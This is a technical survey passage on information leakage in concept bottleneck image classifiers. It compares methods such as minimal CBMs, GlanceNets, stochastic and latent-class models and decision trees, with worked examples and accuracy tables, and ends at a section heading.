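Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, and that every cat image has the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and every dog image (0.96, −0.28). Wang and Paschke give "river bright stone" and "glowing arc monument" as examples of random concepts. If the embeddings of these phrases are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), a cat scores 0.94 on the first phrase and 0.60 on the second, while a dog scores 0.60 and 0.94. A head can then classify every image correctly by subtracting the second score from the first and predicting "cat" if the result is positive, even though neither phrase has anything to do with cats or dogs.

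The same thing happens in d dimensions. Proposition 4.1 of *Concept Flow Models* assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes in the embedding space. With random concept vectors, the classes then very probably remain separable by their concept scores once the number of concepts is on the order of d. This agrees with the earlier theory, in which d independent scores determine the whole embedding. The CLIP version in these experiments produces 512 numbers per image, which fits the result that 512 random phrases did as well as GPT-3's attributes.

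Far fewer random phrases can be enough. Wang and Paschke's flat CBM reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64 of them, which is consistent with Schmalwasser and colleagues' point that natural data vary in relatively few directions.

Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so each score adds new information. They also tested phrases made of random colours followed by "wings". These did better than random words when there were few concepts, because wing colour is relevant to birds, but worse when there were many, presumably because the embeddings of "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions and give the head nearly the same information.

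### Limiting the number of concepts

If leakage grows with the number of scores, one remedy is to let the head use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σ_i Σ_j 1[w_ij ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, w_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket equals 1 if that weight is not zero and 0 otherwise. A model can have thousands of concepts and still have an NEC of 5. To reach that value, the researchers penalise non-zero weights during training and then remove the smallest ones.

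They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. The table gives accuracy at that setting. The first four columns use CLIP's image network, and the last uses a standard image network (ResNet-18) already trained to recognise CUB's birds. LM4CV is Yan and colleagues' method for finding a small set of concepts.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird-trained network |
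|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% | |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's network, the limit works as intended. Random concepts lose much of their accuracy, and VLG-CBM clearly outperforms them. LM4CV does worse than random concepts because its head connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts in total, while the other models can use a different five for each class.

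The control fails in the last column. With a network already trained to recognize the birds, random concepts reach 68.9%, 15 points above LF-CBM and only 7 below VLG-CBM. The network's features probably group the photographs by species, so even random combinations of them reveal a lot, and the head can pick the most useful five of 512 for each species. Capping the number of scores also does not limit the information in each one. An NEC of 5 therefore does not guarantee that there is no leakage, and a random baseline for the same network is still necessary.

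The limit also helps with explanations. In many papers, users see only the five concepts that contributed most to an answer, even if hundreds of others also contributed. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each CUB class. This changed 0.12% of answers for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, but 49% for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, which had no such limit. They also point out that the removal test used on LaBo depends on the NEC, since a model's accuracy reaches its minimum once all the concepts it uses are gone.

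### Splitting the bottleneck into a tree

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model replaces the single list of concepts with a decision tree. Wang and Paschke build the tree by averaging the CLIP embeddings of each class, grouping similar classes step by step, and removing branches that separate the classes poorly. Each branching point, or node, has its own concepts and a small linear head that predicts which branch to follow. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor. For a photograph of a cat, the tree first separates animals from vehicles, then picks out domesticated animals, and finally distinguishes cats from dogs and horses. A flat CBM given the same image used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" as evidence, concepts that belong to the vehicle branch in the tree.

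The second part of Proposition 4.1 states that the tree needs more random concepts than a flat model to leak as much. Each of the tree's m nodes has a different classification problem and needs on the order of d random concepts of its own, so the tree needs m times as many in total. The paper gives an informal argument for this but no proof.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random phrases, for a tree with four nodes.

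| Total random phrases | Flat CBM | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 256 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The tree resists random concepts well when there are few of them, but the gap shrinks to about 2 points at 512 concepts. By the proposition, four nodes should need about four times as many concepts as one. They evidently need fewer to get close, perhaps because a node that only separates animals from vehicles has an easy task. On the five larger data sets, the tree's accuracy with random phrases was only 3 to 7 points below the flat model's. On TinyImageNet, the tree still reached 64.9% with random phrases, compared with 70.8% with meaningful concepts.

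Much of the protection seems to come from using fewer concepts at each decision. With 16 random phrases at every node, the tree scored 76.0%, and a flat model with 16 phrases scored between 72% and 77% in two sets of runs. The tree also has an advantage when the concepts are meaningful. At an NEC of 5 on CIFAR-10, it reached 90.7%, compared with 85.9% for a post-hoc CBM. Without a penalty on the weights, it matched flat models while using far fewer concepts per class.

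Wang and Paschke summarise their results as the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random concepts with meaningful ones. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. A small gain is a good warning sign, because random concepts work nearly as well. A large gain shows that the choice of concepts matters, but the model may still use a concept for something other than what its words mean. For a frame of a weightlifter doing a "clean and jerk", one of the tree's top concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean" in the class name. They acknowledge that the fixed tree assumes the classes form a natural hierarchy, which is not true of every task.

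### When two linear layers become one

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the architecture. If z is the embedding, W_c the matrix that computes the concept scores and W_f the head's weights, the class scores are

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

The two layers are equivalent to a single linear classifier on the embedding, so the model can behave as if the concepts were not there. This has been called the linearity problem. The combined classifier can be any linear classifier only if there are enough concepts, since a model with five concepts can use at most five directions of the embedding, but these models often have hundreds or thousands of concepts.

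To demonstrate the problem, they used random strings such as "yeoxs" and, separately, words from an article on Roman law as concepts for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Linear models reached over 85% accuracy with either set of concepts.

They solve this by adding a second layer to the concept encoder, with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, between the two layers so that the matrices no longer merge. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, while the linear model was hardly affected. The non-linear layer also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Also training the head to imitate a linear probe raised this to about 85.5%.

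The experiment shows that accuracy now depends on the concepts, but it doesn't show that leakage has stopped. With meaningless concepts, accuracy drops 25 points from about 85%, which still leaves roughly 60% on 100 classes. The encoder still learns to reproduce scores that are linear in an image-and-language model's embedding, so if it did this perfectly, the head could use them as before. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the encoder learns the scores of random strings badly, which would fit the large variation between runs. The encoders in the 2021 digit experiments were also non-linear, and they leaked. Tapli and colleagues write that the models trained to imitate a linear probe need further testing for leakage.

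They also propose checking a concept set before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and compute their entropy. A low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum, for 100 equal scores, is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. With SAIL, a newer image-and-language model, the average on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, it was 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law. On CUB, CLIP's average was lower for Roman law (4.42) than for the birds' own attributes (4.46). The check therefore works much better with SAIL than with CLIP, the model that most of these CBMs use.

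### Comparison with expert labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses three data sets that have human concept labels, so it can compare predicted concepts with true ones. Its LEAK score asks whether concepts that should say little about the label say more once a model has predicted them. The procedure sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first concept alone, from the first two, and so on up to all k. One classifier receives the true values and the other the model's predictions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well each does. With ℓ concepts, the gap is the F1 of the predictions minus that of the true values, and

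LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1_true,ℓ)

The denominator is the largest possible total gap, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the predictions give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the negative gap counts as zero. The total is 0.3 out of a possible 1.0, so LEAK is 0.3.

The paper compares an ordinary CBM trained on the expert labels with LaBo, LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and a simple baseline. For the baseline, another image-and-language model, LLaVA, labels each concept yes or no in every training image. The tasks are to detect a red pill shape in 3dshapes, to predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA from 39 other attributes, and to name the species in CUB. Each cell gives the LEAK score, followed by the F1 of the model's own label predictions.

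| Model | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with expert labels | 0.18 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.69 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.66 |
| LaBo | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.27 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.60 |

The clearest case of leakage is LF-CBM on 3dshapes. CLIP's concept annotations had 32% precision and 30% recall, yet LF-CBM predicted the label almost perfectly. On CelebA, LaBo leaked about as much as the expert-labelled model, while the LLaVA baseline and VLG-CBM leaked far more.

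On CUB, the expert-labelled model has the highest LEAK score, but this is weak evidence that the others leak less. LF-CBM identified the species about as well with much less accurate concepts, so it probably relied on information that the concept names do not describe. LEAK can miss this because it counts only the cases where predicted concepts predict the label better than the true values do. CUB's true attributes are enough to identify every species, so poor concept predictions rarely beat them. VLG-CBM scored only 0.06 on 3dshapes because its label predictions were close to random and it had little information to leak.

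All five models also used the experts' list of concepts, which makes the comparison fair but differs from normal practice. The list for CUB has 112 concepts, whereas models of this kind can use up to 10,000 phrases from a language model. The paper suggests that larger vocabularies leak more information about the label even when the concepts are meaningless, and the random-word experiments support this. The paper's scores may therefore understate how much these models leak in ordinary use.

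## Which methods reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

Besides rounding the concepts or raising λ, a designer can penalise extra information in the encoder's outputs, reject unfamiliar inputs, model how the concepts depend on one another, or restrict what the head can do. The autoregressive encoder, the side channel, MixCEM's gate and the tree in the Concept Flow Model are also meant to reduce leakage. When the concept set is incomplete, removing leakage should make a model less accurate, because part of its accuracy came from the leak. A hard model with the same concepts is therefore a fairer benchmark than a leaky soft one.

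### Uncorrelated units can still share information

Concept whitening (2020) replaces a normalisation layer in an image network with one that first transforms its units so that no two are correlated. It then rotates them so that examples of a concept produce their largest values on the unit assigned to it. Removing the correlations is meant to prevent each unit from carrying the others' information.

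Correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose unit 1 outputs −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and unit 2 outputs the square of that number. Their correlation is zero, but they share 0.92 bits of information.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to predict whether a digit is less than 4. They assigned one of the layer's eight units to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", and left the rest free. Most training runs learned only one of the two concepts well. They picked a run that passed the method's own purity checks and trained a small network to predict a concept from a single unit. It could predict "is a 1", "is a 2" or "is a 3" from any unit with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

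The purity checks missed this partly because they reduce each unit's map of values across the image to one number. The model's final layer also receives only one averaged number per map, so the 95% shows what information was available, not what the model used. The final layer's weights were still misleading, at 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

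Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between units instead, provided the concepts are independent. If the concepts are related, two accurate units must share information, and removing it would make at least one of them less accurate.

### Penalising everything but the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compares each unit with its own concept, not with the other units. Its "minimal" CBM adds a penalty to joint training, which now maximises

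log q(y | z) + β · Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) − γ · Σ_j D( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

averaged over the training examples. Here z_j is the value of unit j, to which the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards correct concepts, with β in the role of λ.

The third term is new. It penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, between the distribution of the unit's value given the whole photograph and its distribution given only the true concept. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Its average is never smaller than I(z_j; x | c_j), the information the unit contains about the photograph beyond its own concept. A penalty of zero would therefore rule out leakage about the label, other concepts and irrelevant things such as the colour of the sky.

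In practice, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if present and −3 if absent. The earlier encoder gave "black wing" a logit of 5 for most black-winged species and 8 for one of them. The ordinary concept loss was below 0.01 for both values, but their squared distances from the target are 4 and 25, so the minimal CBM's penalty strongly discourages the difference.

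The penalty does not remove differences in output that come from real uncertainty. If the wings in a photograph have an 80% chance of being black, the output with the lowest expected penalty is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8. At 90%, it is 2.4. The unit's output still varies with its confidence, although the added noise makes the gap of 0.6 hard to detect.

To test the method, the researchers left some known factors or attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the units revealed about them. The score is the share of a hidden factor's entropy that the units remove once the true concepts are known. The researchers computed it by comparing two classifiers, as Makonnen and colleagues did. MPI3D contains images of objects held by a robot arm, and AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species. Each cell gives the score, then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

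| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |
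| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 1.6 / 89.9 |

On the two sets of computer-generated images, a strong penalty removes the hidden factors completely. Accuracy falls by 70 points or more, to about the level of the hard model, so nearly all the lost accuracy had come from the leak. On CIFAR-10 the score falls only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and on CUB it falls by 1.4 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Complete removal remains difficult on varied photographs, according to the paper.

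The score also has two weaknesses. First, it measures the hard model's units before rounding, so the 28.2% does not describe what that model's head receives. Second, it can miss a severe leak. With low γ on 3dshapes, the score was 2.5%, but the model was 100% accurate on a task where the hard model got 29.7%, so nearly all the missing information about the label must have reached the head. The score may have been low because the encoder encoded the label itself, which reveals little about the hidden factors in this test, the floor and wall colours.

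The units of an ordinary CBM also contained information that was useless for the task, such as 20.6% of the entropy of the viewing angle on 3dshapes. The minimal CBM removed all of it, even at low γ. The oracle impurity score (OIS) fell as γ rose. Better concept predictions can also lower OIS, but concept accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly (on CUB, from 96.3% to 95.8%), so OIS more likely fell because impurity did.

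Corrections are simpler than with ordinary logits, because a person's "yes" sets the unit to 3 without a percentile rule. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, ordinary CBMs could become less accurate after many corrections. Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ did best when the program corrected only some of the concepts. However, the method adds another weight, γ, to tune. The missing factors are unknown in real data, so the researchers suggest choosing γ with the help of the OIS, which needs only the annotated concepts.

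### Refusing to answer

Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to the data. In their account, a model leaks when some factors vary in training while others stay fixed, the two groups are statistically related, and the fixed factors then change at test time. For example, an encoder trained only on 4s and 5s might be given a 7 at test time. Adding concept labels does not help, because the better the units match the varying factors, the more information they carry about the related fixed ones.

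The GlanceNet model's encoder produces named concepts and some unnamed factors. The head, a single linear layer, receives only the named concepts, while a decoder reconstructs the image from the concepts and the unnamed factors. Training also pulls the images of each class towards a typical point for that class, its prototype. At test time the model rejects an image if it lies too far from every prototype or if the reconstruction is too poor. After training on images of the digits 4 and 5, it rejects a 3 for the first reason and an 8 for the second. The researchers set the thresholds so that 95% of the training images pass.

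The GlanceNets paper tested its model on the odd-or-even task with digits other than 4 and 5. The leakage score is twice the distance between the model's accuracy and 50%, so an accuracy of 64% counts as 28% leakage. An ordinary CBM scored about 28% and the GlanceNet about 2%. Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet scored about 30%.

Most of this reduction comes from assigning random labels to rejected images. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images, so if the other 15% had leaked as much as before, the random labels alone would have cut the leakage score from 30% to 4.5%. In a second test, on dSprites, the label depended on a shape's position, which had barely varied in training. Leakage was 80% for the ordinary CBM, 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection, and negligible for the GlanceNet with rejection.

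*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that GlanceNets avoid leakage because their units are aligned, meaning that each unit follows one real factor and rises or falls steadily with it. It describes rejection as an extra safeguard for unfamiliar data. GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary CBMs in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar accuracy in 14. But both leakage tests used unfamiliar data, so they don't show whether alignment reduces leakage on familiar data. On the unfamiliar data, alignment without rejection did not help.

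Many models leak on familiar data. In the three-number experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the training and test examples came from the same distribution, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have rejected almost nothing. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also object that the method relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed. A rejected image gets no answer, which may be right for an image of a 7 but is less useful for a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read.

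### Modelling how concepts go together

Suppose the bird in a blurred photograph is either all black or all red. An encoder that predicts each concept separately gives "black wings" and "black tail" a probability of 0.5 each, and cannot express that the wings and tail match. In a jointly trained soft model, the encoder can lower the loss by encoding the match in the exact probabilities. This is called interconcept leakage, and it is less useful for lowering the loss when the model represents the dependence between concepts directly.

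*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with a bell-shaped distribution over all the logits together:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

Here μ(x) contains the average logits and Σ(x) describes how they vary together. The model draws a list of logits, turns each into a probability, draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and passes those values to the head. It repeats this many times and averages the head's predictions. The designer can also use a single Σ for all photographs, which is easier to inspect.

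When a person corrects a concept, the model moves that concept's logit toward the corrected value, as far as a 99% confidence region allows, and updates the correlated logits accordingly. For example, if two logits have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, raising one by 2 raises the expected value of the other by 1.6.

Park uses latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that the model learns without names. One class on CUB groups uniformly black birds from three families. Within each class the concepts are independent:

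p(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · Π_j p(c_j | k, x)

where π_k(x) is the probability that the photograph belongs to class k. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to belong to two latent classes. In one, the wings and the tail each have a 90% chance of being black, and in the other a 10% chance. The overall probability of a black tail is 50%. If a birdwatcher confirms black wings, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first class from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a black tail becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This update is exact, while the stochastic model's is an approximation.

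Neither design stops information about the label from entering the concepts. Modelling dependence can even give it another way in. Suppose two concepts are hidden in every photograph of species A and B, so each has a probability of 0.5. A jointly trained model could draw matching values for A (both 1 or both 0) and opposite values for B. Each concept's probability would be the same for both species, but a head with a hidden layer could tell the species apart by checking whether the two values match. If the pattern is false, the concept loss discourages it to a degree set by λ. Park acknowledges that modelling dependence could in principle increase leakage.

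Both models protect against leakage mainly by giving the head only 0s and 1s. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this as its way of preventing leakage. In Park's shuffled-label test, the latent class model fell to chance, but so did a plain hard model, which treats the concepts as independent. The stochastic model leaked slightly, but differences in correlation between photographs cannot be the cause, because the tested version used one Σ for all photographs. Park also added latent classes to a concept embedding model (CEM). This raised the average accuracy over a series of corrections on CUB from 87.5% to 99.3%, but the head still received vectors, and nothing in the change limits what those vectors contain. The leakage tests did not include this model, and they concern the label, so they do not show whether interconcept leakage falls.

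In terms of accuracy, these methods cost nothing.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB after five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic, with Σ(x) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 38.2% | 87.5% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% | 96.9% |

Part of the latent class model's advantage after corrections comes from a loss term that also trains the head on true concepts. On CIFAR-10, adding this term to the other models raised their average accuracy over a series of corrections by about one point. The latent classes also help. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 35.8% with a single class, which makes the concepts independent, to 38.6% with ten.

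The drawback is mainly computational. With 900 concepts, the stochastic model's concept layer has 104 million parameters, and correcting ten concepts in 512 images takes 1.2 seconds. A latent class model with ten classes has 243,000 parameters and takes about 3 milliseconds. However, its training time grows with the number of classes, and it can train poorly unless a separate clustering step supplies the starting values.

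### A head with fixed connections

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the trained head with a table of 0s and 1s that records which concepts belong to which class. To fill the table, GPT-4 lists the visible parts of each class, such as a beak, and then describes each part's shape, colour or size. The score of a class is the sum of the predicted probabilities of its concepts, so no head can learn to put a large weight on a small difference between two concepts.

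The paper argues that the model can then distinguish two classes only by concepts they do not share. If class B has all of class A's concepts plus others, an image of A would at best give both classes the same score. B would usually score higher, because its additional concepts rarely have a probability of exactly 0. The design therefore works only if every class has a concept of its own.

Information about the class can also enter the concepts through the training labels. For each part, the program uses CLIP to find which descriptions from the image's own class best match the image, and marks those as present. If GPT-4 lists "pointed beak" for one species and not for another, a pointed beak counts as present only in photographs of the first. A bird with a hidden tail still receives a label for its tail. The loss also includes the class prediction, so training favours an encoder that recognises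 the species first and then outputs the concepts that go with it. This resembles the problem with CUB's species-level labels, and fixing the head's weights does not solve it.

The paper reports accuracy comparable to an ordinary image network's and much less leakage than in earlier models. It bases the leakage claim on its concept-removal test, which probably favours this design because each class score is a plain sum of a few assigned concepts.

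### Trees that show where the leak is

Ragkousis and Parbhoo try to locate leakage and keep it in one place. Their method starts with a hard model whose head is a decision tree trained on true concepts. The tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does it have black wings?", until each example reaches a leaf, a group that cannot usefully be divided any further.

The program next calibrates the encoder's probabilities to match its real confidence. Then, for the training examples in each leaf, it replaces the true values of the concepts on the path to that leaf with these probabilities, and keeps the true values of the other concepts. It trains a small new tree on these examples, with the same minimum leaf size as before. Since the true concepts could not split the group, any new split must use information in the probabilities that the true values lack. The new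 tree extends the leaf only if it finds such a split.

In one example from CUB, the concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The new tree separated them by whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. A user can see that this classification depends on the encoder's confidence and can choose to ignore the extra split.

The information gain of a new split is an estimate of the leak. Suppose a leaf contains 50 red-bellied and 50 red-headed woodpeckers, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If the split puts 40 red-bellied and 10 red-headed woodpeckers on one side and the reverse on the other, 0.72 bits remain, so the estimated leak is 0.28 bits.

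The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits described by features such as length and thickness, on CUB using 45 of its 112 attributes, and on predicting the survival of intensive-care patients.

| Model | Digits | CUB | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Hard tree with extended leaves | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Soft tree, sequential training | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
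| Extended leaves, jointly trained encoder (λ = 0.1) | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

On CUB, a tree that confines leakage to its leaves scores about 8 points lower than one that can use the probabilities anywhere, but most of its explanation depends only on the named concepts. The total gain from leaky splits on CUB fell as the researchers added concept groups, as expected if leakage fills gaps in the concept set.

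A confined leak can still be large. On a reduced set of digits, the sequential version extended 3 of 15 leaves, with a largest gain of 0.23 bits. With a jointly trained encoder, the method extended 6 leaves, with a largest gain of 0.97 bits. The joint version is best understood as a way to inspect a leaky model. The gains are also hard to compare with other leakage scores because they exist only for models built this way. The smallest gain was 0.006 bits, which could be chance, since each split is the best of many candidates.

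### Averaging votes instead of probabilities

Hard concepts remove real uncertainty along with the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes a method meant to keep the uncertainty but not the leakage. It uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Dropout normally runs only during training, but here it stays on, and the encoder processes each input several times. The model rounds the predicted concept to 0 or 1 each time, and the head receives the average. If 70 of 100 passes give a 1, the concept's value is 0.7.

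| Data | Soft | Hard | Average of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to the class | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Clusters that overlap completely in one class | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Clusters that overlap slightly in one class | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |

A model without leakage should score about 50% in the first two rows, and averaging votes achieves this. In the third row, uncertainty about the concept is a legitimate sign of the class. Averaging votes recovers most of the accuracy lost to rounding there, but much less in the fourth row. The probabilities have to be rounded before they are averaged, because averaging them unrounded left the leak in place, with accuracies of 83.7% on the first data set and 64.9% on the second.

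The average of the votes is still a number between 0 and 1, and near the boundary it rises with distance, as a probability does. The method leaks less because most inputs produce unanimous votes. A harder task, or an encoder that changes more under dropout, could restore some of the leakage. The evidence comes from artificial clusters and digits. Every prediction requires several passes through the encoder.

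### The methods side by side

The fixed-connection model and the trees are supported only by their own measures. Each of the other methods has at least one check that does not depend on the method itself, though the GlanceNet's score counts every rejection as a random guess.

| Method | Route it blocks | Effect on task accuracy | How researchers checked leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Straight-line relationships between units | Not part of the leakage test | Mahinpei and colleagues predicted concepts from single units, and the leak remained |
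| Minimal CBM | Information in a unit beyond its own concept | With high γ, 4 points lower on CUB and 75 lower on MPI3D | Its own score for hidden factors, and the OIS |
| GlanceNet | Predictions on unfamiliar inputs | Similar on familiar inputs, no answer on rejected ones | A version of the odd-or-even test and a similar test on dSprites |
| Stochastic CBM | Small differences in confidence, through hard concepts | 2.6 points above a hard model on CUB | Park's shuffled labels, with 5.0% against a chance level of 1% |
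| Latent class CBM | The same | 5.1 points above a hard model on CUB | Park's shuffled labels, at chance |
| Fixed connections | Learned weights on small differences | Reported as close to an ordinary network | **Own measure only:** removal of important concepts |
| Trees with extended leaves | Leakage outside the extended leaves | 1 point above a hard tree on CUB, 8 below a soft one | **Own measure only:** information gain of the new splits |
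| Averaged votes | Most differences in confidence | At chance where it should be, 4.5 to 40 points below soft concepts where uncertainty is informative | Accuracy on data where the right score is known |

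## Can a leaky model still be interpretable and correctable?

When the concepts leave out something the task needs, removing leakage lowers accuracy. In a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because some leakage is harmless, useful models often need it, and the right training makes it compatible with corrections.

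### Why a leak-free model may be of little use

Annotating every training image with a long list of concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a later task will need. Researchers can use a language model to generate more concepts, but concept bottleneck models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that their concepts are incomplete too, though badly detected concepts would also lower accuracy.

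When its concepts are incomplete, a model must either leak or lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the loss of accuracy unacceptable for most real uses and cites user studies in which people put accuracy before interpretability.

Critics say that leakage makes models unpredictable to correct, uninterpretable and unsafe. The paper answers the first two criticisms. It accepts the third as legitimate but sets it aside because neural networks of all kinds learn misleading shortcuts. It therefore doesn't address the failures on noisy images described earlier.

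### Benign leakage

The definition splits each concept's representation into a part c̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual rᵢ that it leaves alone. In a hybrid model, which is an ordinary CBM with a side channel, c̄ᵢ is the concept's own unit, and all the concepts share the side channel as their residual. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

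Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all the other concepts". Sufficiency requires the residuals to contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation requires the correctable part of a concept to add as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The three-number experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows why both sufficiency and localisation are needed. The concepts leave out the sign of the third number, so they lack 0.5 bits of information about the label. A side channel that contains this sign supplies the missing information and meets the sufficiency condition. A side channel that contains the label also meets it, but the head can then predict the label without using the concepts, so correcting them does nothing. The localisation condition rules out this second side channel because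 the first concept adds 0 bits once the label is known, whereas its true value adds 0.31 bits to the information in the second concept.

However, a model can fail this condition even when its side channel contains only what the concepts lack. If the side channel contains exactly the missing third sign, the first concept adds 0.5 bit, because it is more informative once the third sign is known, and the model misses the target by 0.19 bits.

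### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | c)), y ) ]

Here g(x | c) is the encoder's output with every concept set to its true value, and E is the average over the training examples. The head therefore trains on corrected concepts as well as predicted ones. Independent training of an ordinary CBM also trains the head on true concepts. In a hybrid model, the side channel stays on, so the head also learns to combine true concepts with leaked information. The extra pass through the head made training one concept embedding model (CEM) take about 10% longer.

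A short proof connects L_int to sufficiency. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts c and the residuals r. If the head is flexible enough, its lowest possible average loss is the uncertainty that remains:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training cannot change H(y | c), so the only way to lower the loss further is to raise I(y; r | c). This term can be at most I(y; x | c), and r is sufficient when the two are equal.

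The proof does not establish whether training produces localisation. A model whose side channel contained the label would also minimise L_int, even if its head ignored every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that this should not happen because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, and using a concept value that the correction already supplies is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

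In one experiment that supports this, 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network were set to the true values of 22 bird attributes when computing L_int. Nothing penalised the network for predicting the attributes wrongly. Even so, its accuracy rose when these units were corrected, and their uncorrected values predicted the attributes with a mean AUC of 81%.

### A leaky model that scores well

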